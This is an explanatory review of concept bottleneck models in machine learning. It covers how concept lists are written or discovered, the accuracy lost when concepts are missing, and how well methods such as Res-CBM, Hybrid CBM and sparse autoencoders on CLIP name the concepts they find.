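# Do Concept Bottleneck Models Discover Useful New Concepts, and at What Cost to Accuracy and Interpretability?

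## What is a concept bottleneck, and what if its concept list is too short?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first scores an input on a set of concepts, which are properties people can understand, such as "red wing" for a photograph or "legal language" for a document. It then computes its answer from those scores alone. In the original design, people chose the concepts before training, but many newer methods let the model find some or all of them.

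These methods find concepts that a list lacks, and such concepts can recover accuracy lost when the list is too short. It is much less certain that people can understand them. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested five CBMs that train without concept labels, and all five scored low on how closely the image regions behind a single concept resemble one another.

### Scores first, then the answer

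Researchers had built models of this kind by 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its present name. The paper defines the model as f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into k scores, one per concept, and f turns those scores into a prediction of the answer y. Usually f is a single linear layer, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so a reader can see how much each concept contributed.

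In most current CBMs, g has two parts. An encoder, usually a large network already trained on other data, turns the image or text into a vector of numbers, and a second part computes the concept scores from that vector. The encoder is as opaque as any other neural network, so people can inspect only how the model gets from the scores to the answer.

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 112 yes-or-no concepts for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird photographs came from CUB, a collection of 11,788 images. Every training example had labels for both the concepts and the answer.

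With both sets of labels there are two errors for training to reduce. The concept loss measures how far the scores lie from the concept labels, and the task loss measures how far the prediction lies from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g actually produces.
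- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ favours the answer over the concepts.

At λ = 0 nothing ties the middle layer to the concepts, so the model is an ordinary network. Researchers judge a CBM against a black-box baseline, which is an ordinary network built for the same task without a concept layer. On the birds, the baseline got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint CBM 19.9%, and the other two CBMs about 24%. On the X-rays, the joint and sequential CBMs were slightly better than the baseline. So using a good concept list need not reduce accuracy much, at least on tasks where specialists had already worked out which properties matter.

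The concept layer also allows intervention, in which a person changes a score by hand and the model recomputes its answer. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that score. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true labels, and correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Intervention works only if the scores track the concepts. In a joint model with λ set too low, putting in the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

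A concept's score can be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft, meaning any value in between. Soft scores make training easier. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that most CBMs use them. But a soft score can also carry information about the answer beyond what its concept means, a fault called leakage.

### Who writes the list

Subject experts wrote the concept lists for the first CBMs. This approach takes a lot of work, because someone has to label every example for each added concept. From 2022 onwards, researchers began using language models to write the lists instead.

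In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of a class name or of another concept, and concepts that hardly ever appeared in the training images. The final lists ran from 128 concepts for a ten-class task to 4,505 for ImageNet, a standard image collection with a thousand classes. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) presented LaBo, a method that used GPT-3 to write 500 sentences per class. A second model cut the sentences into short phrases, and a selection step kept phrases that were associated with few classes and did not repeat one another.

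Nobody had labelled images for these concepts, so both methods relied on CLIP, a vision-language model. CLIP maps images and text into the same vector space, where a picture of a bird and the words "red wing" are close together if they match. Yang and colleagues used that closeness directly as the concept score. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a concept layer on top of another encoder so that the layer's scores rose and fell with CLIP's.

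When the encoder stays fixed, the fairest comparison is a linear probe, a single linear layer trained directly on the encoder's output. The probe gets the same information as the CBM but doesn't have to predict through the concepts. With all the training data, LaBo's accuracy averaged 85.7% over eleven image datasets, against 87.4% for the linear probe. With one training image per class, LaBo led by 63.4% to 51.7%, presumably because GPT-3 supplied knowledge about the classes that a single image could not. On ImageNet, the label-free CBM reached 72.0%, against 76.1% for the ordinary network it started from.

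A concept list written by a language model is as fixed as one written by an expert. The system gave GPT-3 class names but no images, and used the training images only afterwards, to remove candidates. If two species differ in a marking that GPT-3 did not mention, more data will not add that marking to the list. Concepts from either source are therefore known concepts, while a discovered concept is one that was not on the list and that a method finds in the data or inside a network. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still builds its lists by asking GPT-4 two of the same three questions.

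### How much a missing concept can cost

Suppose that all concepts are hard and that the model scores every one of them correctly. The final classifier then receives nothing except a pattern c of zeros and ones. Two inputs with the same pattern are identical to it, and it must give both the same answer. Its best choice is whichever answer y is most common among the inputs with that pattern, and this is right with probability max P(y | c), the largest of the probabilities of the possible answers given c. Weighting each pattern by how often it occurs gives the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach from those concepts:

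best accuracy = Σ P(c) · max P(y | c), summed over all patterns c

Take four equally common bird species and a list of two concepts.

| Species | Red wing | Hooked bill |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Half of all birds show the pattern (1,0), split evenly between A and B, so the best guess is right half the time and contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to accuracy. The patterns (0,1) and (0,0) each cover a quarter of the birds and identify a single species, so each contributes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The limit is therefore 75%. A larger encoder or a million more photographs would not raise it, and neither would intervention, since A and B have the same true scores. Adding a third concept that separates A from B, such as "striped crown", would give each species its own pattern and raise the limit to 100%. A third concept that separated only C from D would leave the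 limit at 75%, because the first two concepts already distinguish them.

For one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no answer, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) expresses the same accuracy limit as one half plus half the average difference in probability between the more likely and less likely answers, given whether the concept is present. If both answers are equally likely whether or not the concept is present, that difference is zero and the limit is 50%.

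Researchers call a list complete when it contains all the information the task needs. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures completeness as the best accuracy obtainable from the concepts minus the accuracy of random guessing, divided by the full model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. If the full model is always right, the two-concept bird list scores (75 − 25) / (100 − 25), or two thirds. The paper also shows that a single missing concept can reduce completeness from 1 to 0. Suppose there are m independent concepts, each present half the time, and the answer is whether the number present is odd. Without any one of them, it is impossible to do better than chance. The accuracy lost when a concept is missing therefore depends on how that concept combines with the others, and the length of the list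 is a poor guide to it.

A known concept can also stand in, partly, for a missing one that tends to occur with it. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, worked this out for concepts that vary continuously and follow a bell curve, with a yes-or-no answer that depends on their weighted sum. The best accuracy from the known concepts is then

½ + (1/π) · arctan √(S/N)

where S is the variance in that weighted sum that the known concepts can predict, and N is the variance they cannot, including random noise in the labels. When the two are equal the limit is 75%. Correlation with the missing concept does not always help, because it can also cancel part of the signal in the known ones and shrink S. Across 600 simulated datasets, CBMs did worse when the missing concept's correlations ran against the pattern among the known concepts than when they reinforced it. Black-box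 accuracy did not differ significantly between those two conditions, so the task itself had not become harder.

Real concept lists can be far too short. PartImageNet, a dataset with labels for the parts of objects, has 40 concepts for 158 classes. Alshami and colleagues trained three CBMs with hard concepts on it, and all three predicted 98% of the concepts correctly but only 9–10% of the classes. A classifier given the true concept labels reached about 12%, and the black-box baseline reached 77%. The concepts are coarse parts that many classes share, so they don't separate the classes well, even though forty yes-or-no concepts allow more than a trillion patterns. CBMs with soft concepts reached 71–75% from the same list, far above the 12% from true labels, probably because of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports the same behaviour under controlled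 conditions. With an incomplete list, accuracy held up when the concept loss had little weight and fell when it had a lot.

The cleanest test of a single missing concept is in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), which used generated pictures of two types of fictional robot. A known rule determined each robot's type from its body parts, including whether its feet were pointed or flat. One concept list included that distinction. Another replaced it with the six specific foot shapes in the training pictures, to imitate annotators who had seen only part of the range. The test pictures had ten foot shapes. For a robot with one of the four unseen shapes, all six foot concepts are correctly "false", so they no longer show whether its feet are pointed.

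After the experimenters corrected every concept, the CBM with the six foot shapes was right on 77% of the robots with unseen feet and 92% of the others. The CBM with the proper foot concept was right on 91% and 93%. Its overall accuracy was more than four points above the black-box baseline's 88%, while the six-shape CBM's was about two points below the baseline. The six-shape CBM's concept list had a gap even though it was the longer list, with twelve concepts against seven.

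Still, designers can't keep adding concepts until the gap closes. Knab and colleagues describe the aim as a set of concepts that is sufficient for the task but small enough for users to inspect, and a list of 4,505 is already hard to inspect.

### What "new" and "useful" can mean

A concept may be new only in the sense that it was missing from the list, even though ordinary words describe it well. "Pointed feet" and "striped crown" are examples. Anyone who noticed that such a concept was missing could have added it, and checking that it is new in this sense takes little more than reading the list.

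Other concepts are ones people would not think to write down but recognise once they see examples. Koh and colleagues point to a 2015 experiment by Cheng and Bernstein, who showed crowdworkers pairs of examples and asked how the two differed. The answers served as concepts for telling painters apart and for detecting deceptive reviews. Several discovery methods similarly find a recurring pattern in the data first, then have a person or a language model name it from examples.

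In the most ambitious sense, a new concept is one that people do not yet have. Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, which the person can't explain without a third concept, depth. This is a thought experiment, and showing that a model had really found such a concept would take much stronger evidence than showing that a concept was missing from a list. A pattern that nobody can put into words may be a concept people lack, or it may not be a single concept at all. Yeh and colleagues noted early on that a set of discovered concepts can be nearly complete and still make no sense to people.

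"Useful" is just as vague. A concept is useful for prediction if it raises accuracy on new inputs. It is useful for correction if a person can check its score and improve the model's answer by changing it. To measure how useful a whole model is for correction, Skirzyński and colleagues take its accuracy after people have corrected its concepts and subtract the accuracy of a black box that nobody can correct.

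Changes that make a model more accurate can make human corrections less useful. In the robot experiment, the model did no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees. Forcing that concept's weight to zero made the model more accurate when nobody corrected its concepts. But it also cut the benefit of correcting all the concepts from about 8 points to 1 or 2, because the knees concept needed correcting most often. Adding a discovered concept without a name may also raise accuracy, but a person who does not know what the concept refers to cannot tell whether its score is wrong.

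The remaining use of a new concept is to teach people something about birds or knees that holds outside the model, which accuracy doesn't measure. In the four-species example, "striped crown" raises the highest possible accuracy from 75% to 100%, and anyone with a photograph could check it, but an ornithologist would learn nothing from it.

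## How can missing concepts be added to an existing list?

One way to extend an incomplete concept list is to keep it and add trainable components to the model, which learn what the task needs but the list lacks. Nobody has to know in advance what is missing, but it is harder to describe what the components have learned after training. The earliest methods left them unlabeled, while later ones try to attach a phrase to each.

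### Extra capacity without names

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) added unlabelled units to the concept layer beside the labelled ones. For the CUB bird dataset, the layer had the usual 112 known concepts and 144 extra units. The concept loss applied only to the 112, while the task loss applied to the whole layer. A third loss trained a small network to tell whether scores and encoder features came from the same image, which forced the scores to keep information about the image. Only half of the extra units could be active at once.

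To see what the extra units learned, Sawada and Nakamura replaced randomly chosen known concepts with unlabelled units, keeping the layer at 112 units. The error on bird species hardly changed, but the layer's match with the original human concepts fell about as fast as in an ordinary CBM that had lost the same labels. The new units had made up for the missing information without relearning the missing concepts. In a second task, choosing a driving action from a street scene, one unlabelled unit responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead all at once. Sawada and Nakamura called such a unit an entangled set of several concepts and left separating them as an open problem.

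Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, did without separate units. Their method turns an already trained network into a CBM by fitting a classifier g to the concept scores. A hybrid version then freezes g and adds a second linear layer r, which runs straight from the encoder's vector to the answer:

prediction = g(concept scores) + r(encoder vector)

Since g no longer changes, r learns only to correct g's errors. For example, r can use a feature of a skin lesion that the concept list leaves out. Deleting r restores the plain CBM. The path through r is a residual channel, which carries information to the answer without passing through any concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that r changed predictions mostly where g was wrong, but they warned that r may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

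No part of r corresponds to a single concept, and correcting a known concept does not change r's contribution. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that adding r did not significantly affect how fast accuracy rose as people corrected concepts.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, link the two paths. Their model has unnamed residual variables, 20 by default, and learns how each of them varies together with the known concepts. With one concept and one residual variable, the rule for an intervention is

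change in residual = (covariance of residual and concept ÷ variance of concept) × change in concept

If a concept's covariance with a residual is half the concept's variance, raising the concept's underlying score by 2 raises the residual by 1. Training also penalises wrong answers given after all known concepts have been corrected, so the model cannot simply ignore the corrections. The scheme needs residuals that are partly related to the listed concepts, because correcting the concepts does not change a residual that is independent of them all, and a residual they fully determine adds no information. The residual variables still have no names, so a person can influence them by correcting concepts but cannot check whether their values are right.

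Hidden variables do not always add concepts to a list. The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) sorts images into hidden groups, each with a typical combination of known concepts. On CUB, one group held uniformly black birds from three different families. When someone corrects a concept, the groups that fit the correction become more likely, and the model updates the other known concepts to match. This makes the known concepts easier to correct, but the model still predicts the answer from them alone, so the accuracy limit in the earlier example of four species would stay at 75%.

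### Trading learned vectors for phrases

In CLIP's shared space, a concept is a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the image's vector. The concept vector can come from a phrase, but training can also produce one that doesn't correspond to any phrase. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Res-CBM, which first learns unnamed vectors and then replaces them with words.

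The method starts from two lists. The candidate bank contains nouns and adjectives from descriptions of a large image collection. The base list contains the candidates that also appear in a general concept library, or that ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, links to the classes. Then the steps are:

1. Add a few random vectors, called residual vectors. For each batch of images, first update the classifier that uses only the base concepts. Then hold that classifier fixed and update the residual vectors and their weights, so that they learn what the base concepts could not do.
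2. Delete one residual vector. Add a new vector to the base list, starting at the average of the base concepts plus some noise.
3. Train the new vector on the task together with the base concepts, and penalise it for being far from the candidate phrases. The penalty is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the five nearest candidates. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)
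4. Let the remaining residual vectors adjust, and repeat until none is left.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this added 10 concepts to a base list of 237. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it added 15 to a base list of 372.

Deleting a residual vector reopens a gap, and the method searches for a new vector that helps fill it and lies near a known phrase. This search doesn't start from the deleted vector, so the new phrase is not a translation of it. The result depends on how heavily the method weights the penalty for distance from known phrases. When Shang and colleagues gave it little weight, the vectors ended up far from every phrase, and choosing a phrase for them was much like choosing at random. With a heavy weight, the vectors settled near some phrase too early, and the search for better ones stopped.

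One discovered concept, "rough", helped to separate hawthorn fruit from peaches, and anyone can check whether a fruit looks rough in a photograph. Another, "nectar", helped to separate honeybees from dragonflies. Nectar is rarely visible in a photograph of a bee, so the concept probably responds to the flowers that bees sit on. If so, a bee in flight would get a low score and a dragonfly on a flower a high one.

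Res-CBM also cannot name anything outside its candidate bank. Shang and colleagues concede that common words do not distinguish closely related birds or flowers well, and they suggest building specialised banks for such tasks. That would help, but someone would have to guess in advance which specialised words might be missing, a problem the method was meant to avoid.

### What the nearest phrase leaves out

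A small example shows what can go wrong when a word replaces a learned vector. Suppose training has found the vector u = (0.8, 0.6), which responds to striped crowns, and the bank contains only "striped" at (1, 0) and "pale" at (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so their dot products are their cosine similarities. The similarity of u is 0.8 to "striped" and 0.6 to "pale", so "striped" is the nearest word.

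In a hypothetical example, a photograph at (0.5, 0.5) shows species A, which has a striped crown, and a photograph at (0.5, −0.5) shows species B, which has a striped breast.

| Photograph | Score from u | Score from "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Species B | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Only the learned vector u separates the two species, even though "striped" has a similarity of 0.8 to it. The word misses the part (0, 0.6) of u, which contains the whole difference between the two birds. In general, a phrase with similarity s leaves out a part of length √(1 − s²), which is about 0.31 even at s = 0.95. This loss matters if the task uses the missing part, which can't be determined from the similarity alone.

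OpenCBM, introduced by Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) in *Explain via Any Concept*, adds phrases to a list until little is left unexplained. It trains an image classifier whose encoder produces vectors close to CLIP's, then rewrites the classifier's vector for each class as a weighted sum of phrase vectors. A user supplies the first phrases, and the method finds the weights that bring the sum closest to the class vector. To explain what remains of the class vector, it searches a larger bank for the phrase whose vector is most similar or most opposed to the remainder, subtracts as much of that phrase as it can, and repeats until the remainder is small.

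If u is the class vector in the example, the first step takes 0.8 of "striped" and leaves (0, 0.6). The second takes 0.6 of "pale" and leaves nothing. Together, the two words give the photographs exactly the same scores as u did, 0.7 and 0.1. But a reader of the explanation would still wrongly conclude that the model responds to a striped, pale bird, when u responded to a striped crown.

OpenCBM's real output has similar oddities. Tan and colleagues used it to find concepts missing from an existing CUB list for a bird called the yellow-breasted chat. The first phrases it found included "tree" from one bank and "melodious song" from another. They suggest that the method selects more varied phrases when the visual ones are not accurate enough, and that this might inspire experts to discover something. Since photographs contain no sound, a simpler explanation is that the vector for "melodious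 song" happened to point in a useful direction.

Some evidence suggests that the words connect to what the classifier uses. When Tan and colleagues removed the direction of a species' name from the classifier, accuracy on that species fell in about 174 of 200 cases. But this tests class names, which are much easier for CLIP than details of plumage.

A small remainder is weak evidence that the right phrases have been found, because random phrases also shrink it. When Tan and colleagues sampled phrases at random from the list GPT-3 wrote for LaBo's bird task, the approximation error fell from 288 with 5% of the list to 32 with 20%. They also note that unlimited combinations of vectors can rebuild the same remainder, and that most of these mean nothing to people. OpenCBM restricts the search to phrases people can read, but this does not ensure that the phrases describe the model accurately.

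### Keeping the vector and writing a name for it

Replacing a learned vector with a word can change the model's prediction. *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025) introduces Hybrid CBM, which avoids this by keeping the vector in the model and generating a name for it afterwards. The name may then describe the vector inaccurately, but it doesn't affect the prediction.

The model has two concept banks, of equal size by default. The static bank holds phrases from GPT-3.5, which CLIP turns into fixed vectors. The dynamic bank holds trainable vectors, and each class gets its own share of them. Besides the usual task loss, three others shape the dynamic bank:

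- The discriminability loss pulls each vector towards images of its own class and away from images of other classes. It also steers the vector towards a similarity of 0.85 with the class name.
- The orthogonality loss penalises overlap, both among the dynamic vectors of a class and between the dynamic and static banks. This keeps the model from learning a concept that is already on the list.
- The alignment loss makes the dynamic vectors, taken together, spread out through the space in the way that the static ones do.

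The last two losses are compatible because the orthogonality loss pushes individual vectors to differ from the listed phrases, while the alignment loss pushes the bank as a whole to resemble a set of phrases. Without the alignment loss, a learned vector could lie in a region where CLIP never places text, and a readable name would describe it poorly.

The names come from a translator, a small language model with the GPT-2 design that Liu and colleagues trained to reverse CLIP's text encoder, turning a vector into a phrase. Its training data included about 1.7 million phrases and 567,000 image-caption pairs. Unlike Res-CBM, the method can produce names that aren't in any concept bank, because the translator generates the phrases itself.

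Liu and colleagues computed four scores on CUB to judge whether the concept names were understandable, visually relevant and factually accurate. Purity is the similarity between a class's concepts and its name, and separation is how much the concepts of different classes differ. For the semantics score, GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase belonged to one of the bird classes. For image relevance, GPT-4o received a photograph and judged the five concepts that contributed most to its classification.

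| Concepts | Purity | Separation | Semantics | Image relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5, best selection | 19.3% | 86.2% | 38.3% | 48.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5, random selection | 19.2% | 82.4% | 30.9% | 47.3% |
| Learned, task loss only | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Learned, with discriminability loss | 71.9% | 76.9% | 30.0% | 34.8% |
| Learned, with all losses | 39.8% | 80.0% | 32.8% | 46.2% |

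When models were trained with the task loss alone, the translator's names were almost never acceptable. Yet their accuracy, averaged over several datasets, was within half a percentage point of that of models trained with all the losses. A model can therefore classify about as well using vectors that don't correspond to any words, so high accuracy is no reason to trust the names.

With all the losses, the learned concepts scored nearly as well as the written ones. That is a real improvement, but the written concepts are a weak baseline, since GPT-4o accepted fewer than half of them. The test was also lenient, because GPT-4o had to judge only whether a concept had any form of relationship with the image. In the paper's illustration, the learned concepts for a small yellowish bird include "yellowish throat" but also "lays 3-5 eggs". The second may well be true of the species, and a lenient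 judge might accept it, but the vector cannot be detecting it in a photograph. The translator was trained on phrases that GPT-3.5 wrote about each class, which often describe habits and diet, so it presumably reproduces such facts.

The purity score is also doubtful because a concept very close to the name of a species mostly repeats the answer. If a model classifies a bird as a palm warbler because it scores high on something like "palm warbler", the user learns nothing about why the bird belongs to that species. Yet Liu and colleagues treat high purity as good, and by this measure the learned concepts are about twice as pure as the written ones.

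### Labels from a model's own concept vectors

A trained model sometimes already contains the missing information. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each known concept by a vector instead of a single number, so it can also encode details that the concept's name doesn't cover. Skirzyński and colleagues checked this with their fictional robots, where they knew which concept was missing. The CEM had encoded the missing foot shape but made little use of it.

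In *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik find such details by clustering. They collect a known concept's vectors from all the training examples where the model judged the concept present, or from all those where it judged it absent, and split them into clusters. Examples in the largest cluster are labelled as having the new concept, the farthest examples are labelled as not having it, and the 70% of the set in between is marked as unsure. The method then trains a new CEM from scratch with the extra labels and repeats the process, discarding duplicates of existing concepts. In tests, it found ten new concepts on each of four datasets, although this took about 14 hours on a set of animal photographs.

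Hill and colleagues interpreted the new concepts by matching them to human concepts held back from training. Most had a match, and the retrained models could often predict the matched concept well. But the match could be loose. One concept, found in pictures of pairs of handwritten digits, was matched to "the second digit is one". The examples with that label included surprisingly few pairs whose first digit was zero, so the discovered concept was narrower than the human one. Loose matches may be why correcting the discovered concepts hardly improved the models' answers.

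The evaluation also discarded any discovered concept that matched nothing in the held-back set. It could show that the method recovers concepts people already have, but it would have counted a concept new to people as a failure.

### A sign that the list conflicts with the network

Before using any of these methods, someone must already have decided that the list is too short. Low accuracy is one sign that it is, though noisy concept scores may also lower accuracy. Parisini and colleagues propose a more specific test, which looks for contradictions, which they call concept frustration, between the known concepts and the directions a network uses.

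The test needs three models trained on the same encoder: a CBM with the known concepts, a black-box classifier, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE rewrites each encoder vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns without concept labels. The known concepts and SAE directions are then vectors in the same space, and the test compares them three at a time.

Take two known concepts, a and b, and an SAE direction d. If a and b both point the same way as d, or both point against it, then one would expect a and b to go together. If one points with d and the other against it, one would expect a and b to oppose each other. The triple is frustrated when the actual relation between a and b has the opposite sign:

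sign of sim(a, b) ≠ sign of sim(a, d) · sim(b, d)

The score for each pair of known concepts a and b is the largest absolute value of sim(a, d) · sim(b, d) among the directions d that conflict with the pair. Suppose sim(a, b) is −0.5, sim(a, d) is −0.7 and sim(b, d) is −0.6 for some direction d. The product of the last two is +0.42, which has the opposite sign to sim(a, b), so the pair's score is at least 0.42. In the flat-Earth example, a and b are the distances to the two poles, and d is depth, which shortens both distances.

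Ordinary cosine similarity counts every difference between two vectors, including differences irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues instead weight directions by how strongly they change the black box's prediction. They average over many inputs near the decision boundary, where the black box is undecided, because at any single input only one direction changes the prediction, and no triple can be in conflict along a single direction.

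In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, this weighted score was higher on the round Earth (p = 0.005), while the ordinary version did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.12). The larger set of simulations gave the same result. It also showed that a missing concept can, through frustration, make the CBM's scores for the known concepts less accurate.

Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but strongly emotional headlines score higher on both, so emotional intensity is the frustrating concept. The second was telling gulls from terns using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the third concept. In both tasks, the score for the first two concepts was lower in a CBM that also included the third, as the theory predicts.

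The evidence from these two tasks is thin. Each comparison used ten overlapping splits of one dataset, and the p-value was 0.0488 both times, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also picked the concepts because the labels already showed the conflict, so the test confirmed a known gap. The test would probably miss many other gaps, because a missing concept need not cause a contradiction if it is unrelated to the known concepts or fits their pattern. When the test does find a conflict, it returns an unnamed SAE direction that someone still has to interpret.

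## How can concepts be found without any list?

The methods described so far extend or repair a list of known concepts. Others start without a list and look for concepts inside a trained encoder. They split the encoder's vectors into recurring directions, treat each direction as a candidate concept, and work out afterwards what it refers to. Because the candidates come from the encoder, it can certainly detect them, whereas it can't detect every property that a language model might list. But there are thousands of candidates, and many have no clear meaning, so much of the work in the newest methods is filtering out the unclear ones.

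### Splitting an encoder's vector into concepts

One version of CLIP's image encoder turns a photograph into 1,024 numbers. A single number is a poor candidate for a concept because it is usually polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have numbers, so each property corresponds to a direction in the vector space, a particular mixture of many numbers. An SAE, like the one in the test for concept frustration, is meant to recover these directions.

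Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built the basic pipeline that several later methods modify. Their SAE takes the CLIP vector a of an image, multiplies it by a matrix W of learned weights, and sets negative results to zero:

c = max(0, W a)

The results c₁, c₂ and so on are the concept scores. The SAE's decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a sum of learned directions p₁, p₂ and so on, each multiplied by its score:

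â = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₕpₕ

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the scores:

loss = ‖â − a‖² + λ₁ · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ)

The penalty pushes most scores to zero, so only a few concepts represent each image. The number of concepts, h, is much larger than the length of the vector. For the encoder that produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, Rao and colleagues used 8,192 concepts. They trained the SAE on CC3M, a large collection of web images, without labels or a classification task.

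Suppose the vectors have two numbers and the SAE has three concepts, with directions p₁ = (1, 0), p₂ = (0, 1) and p₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). Each row of W is 0.9 times the matching direction. A photograph of a gull on a beach has the vector a = (1.0, 0.5). Multiplying by W gives 0.9, 0.45 and −0.18, which becomes 0. The decoder rebuilds the vector as (0.9, 0.45), with a squared error of 0.0125. With λ₁ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.27, and the loss is 0.2825.

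Scores of 1.0 and 0.5 would have rebuilt the vector perfectly, but their penalty alone would have been 0.30. The SAE therefore reaches a lower total loss with scores that are slightly too small. This side effect, called shrinkage, is one reason later methods replaced the penalty.

To name a concept, Rao and colleagues ran the 20,000 most common English words through CLIP's text encoder T and chose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the concept's direction:

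name of concept j = the word v that maximises cos(pⱼ, T(v))

In the example, let the vocabulary be "gull" at (0.96, 0.28), "beach" at (0.28, 0.96) and "forest" at (−0.8, 0.6). The similarities are:

| Direction | "gull" | "beach" | "forest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.96 | 0.28 | −0.80 |
| p₂ | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| p₃ | −0.35 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The three concepts become "gull", "beach" and "forest". If "forest" were not in the vocabulary, p₃ would also get the name "beach", with a similarity of only 0.60. Similarly, in practice, two discovered concepts that responded to different kinds of bridge both got the name "bridge". When Rao and colleagues deleted that word from the vocabulary, the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the concepts got those names instead.

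The last step is a linear classifier on the concept scores. Its training loss is the usual classification loss plus λ₂ times the sum of the absolute weights, so many weights end up at or near zero. If the class "waterbird" has a weight of 1 for "gull" and 2 for "beach", the photograph scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.8. Anyone inspecting the model can immediately see that half of this score comes from "beach", which is part of the background.

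Only this classifier depends on the task. Rao and colleagues used the same discovered concepts to classify everyday objects and scenes in four datasets, usually at least as accurately as CBMs with lists written for each task. The drawback is that the SAE finds whatever is common in its own training images. It found colours, objects, places and activities such as sleeping, but not fine details such as the parts of a bird's body.

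A small survey suggests that the SAE separates concepts better than the individual numbers in CLIP's vector do. Rao and colleagues showed 22 people the twelve highest-scoring images for each of 15 SAE concepts and nine of CLIP's numbers, and people found the SAE concepts more coherent. But concepts were less coherent when their directions were less similar to their nearest words. Some of the 2,000 concepts with the lowest similarity seemed to have no common theme that people could recognise. The SAE's loss penalises having many active concepts but doesn't measure whether people can understand them.

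### Keeping the number of active concepts low

A person can't read an explanation with hundreds of active concepts, but an SAE with very few active concepts rebuilds the vector badly. A TopK SAE controls this balance directly by keeping the k highest scores for each image and setting the others to zero. This avoids shrinkage, but it allows the same number of concepts for every image, whether it shows a blank wall or a crowded market.

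Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE for many values of k at once. They called it a Matryoshka SAE, or MSAE, after the Russian dolls that fit inside each other, because the concepts kept at a small k are always among those kept at a larger one. The values of k are powers of two, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors:

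loss = Σ αᵢ · ‖a − âᵢ‖²

Here âᵢ is the vector rebuilt from the kᵢ highest scores, and αᵢ is a weight. One version of the method makes this weight larger for small k. In the gull example, with scores of 1.0 and 0.5, keeping one concept gives (1.0, 0) and an error of 0.25, while keeping two gives no error. Training reduces both errors together, so the strongest concepts have to describe the image roughly on their own, and weaker ones add detail. After training, the limit on k is no longer needed, and each image can use as many concepts as it requires.

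On ImageNet, the version of MSAE that favours small k left 0.7% of the variation in CLIP's vectors unexplained, with 83% of the scores at zero. An SAE with the ordinary penalty left 0.4% unexplained, with 65% at zero, and a TopK SAE left 1.1%, with 90% at zero. By these figures, MSAE is a useful compromise between the other two designs. But about 17% of its 6,144 concepts still have nonzero scores, which is about a thousand per image and far more than a person could read.

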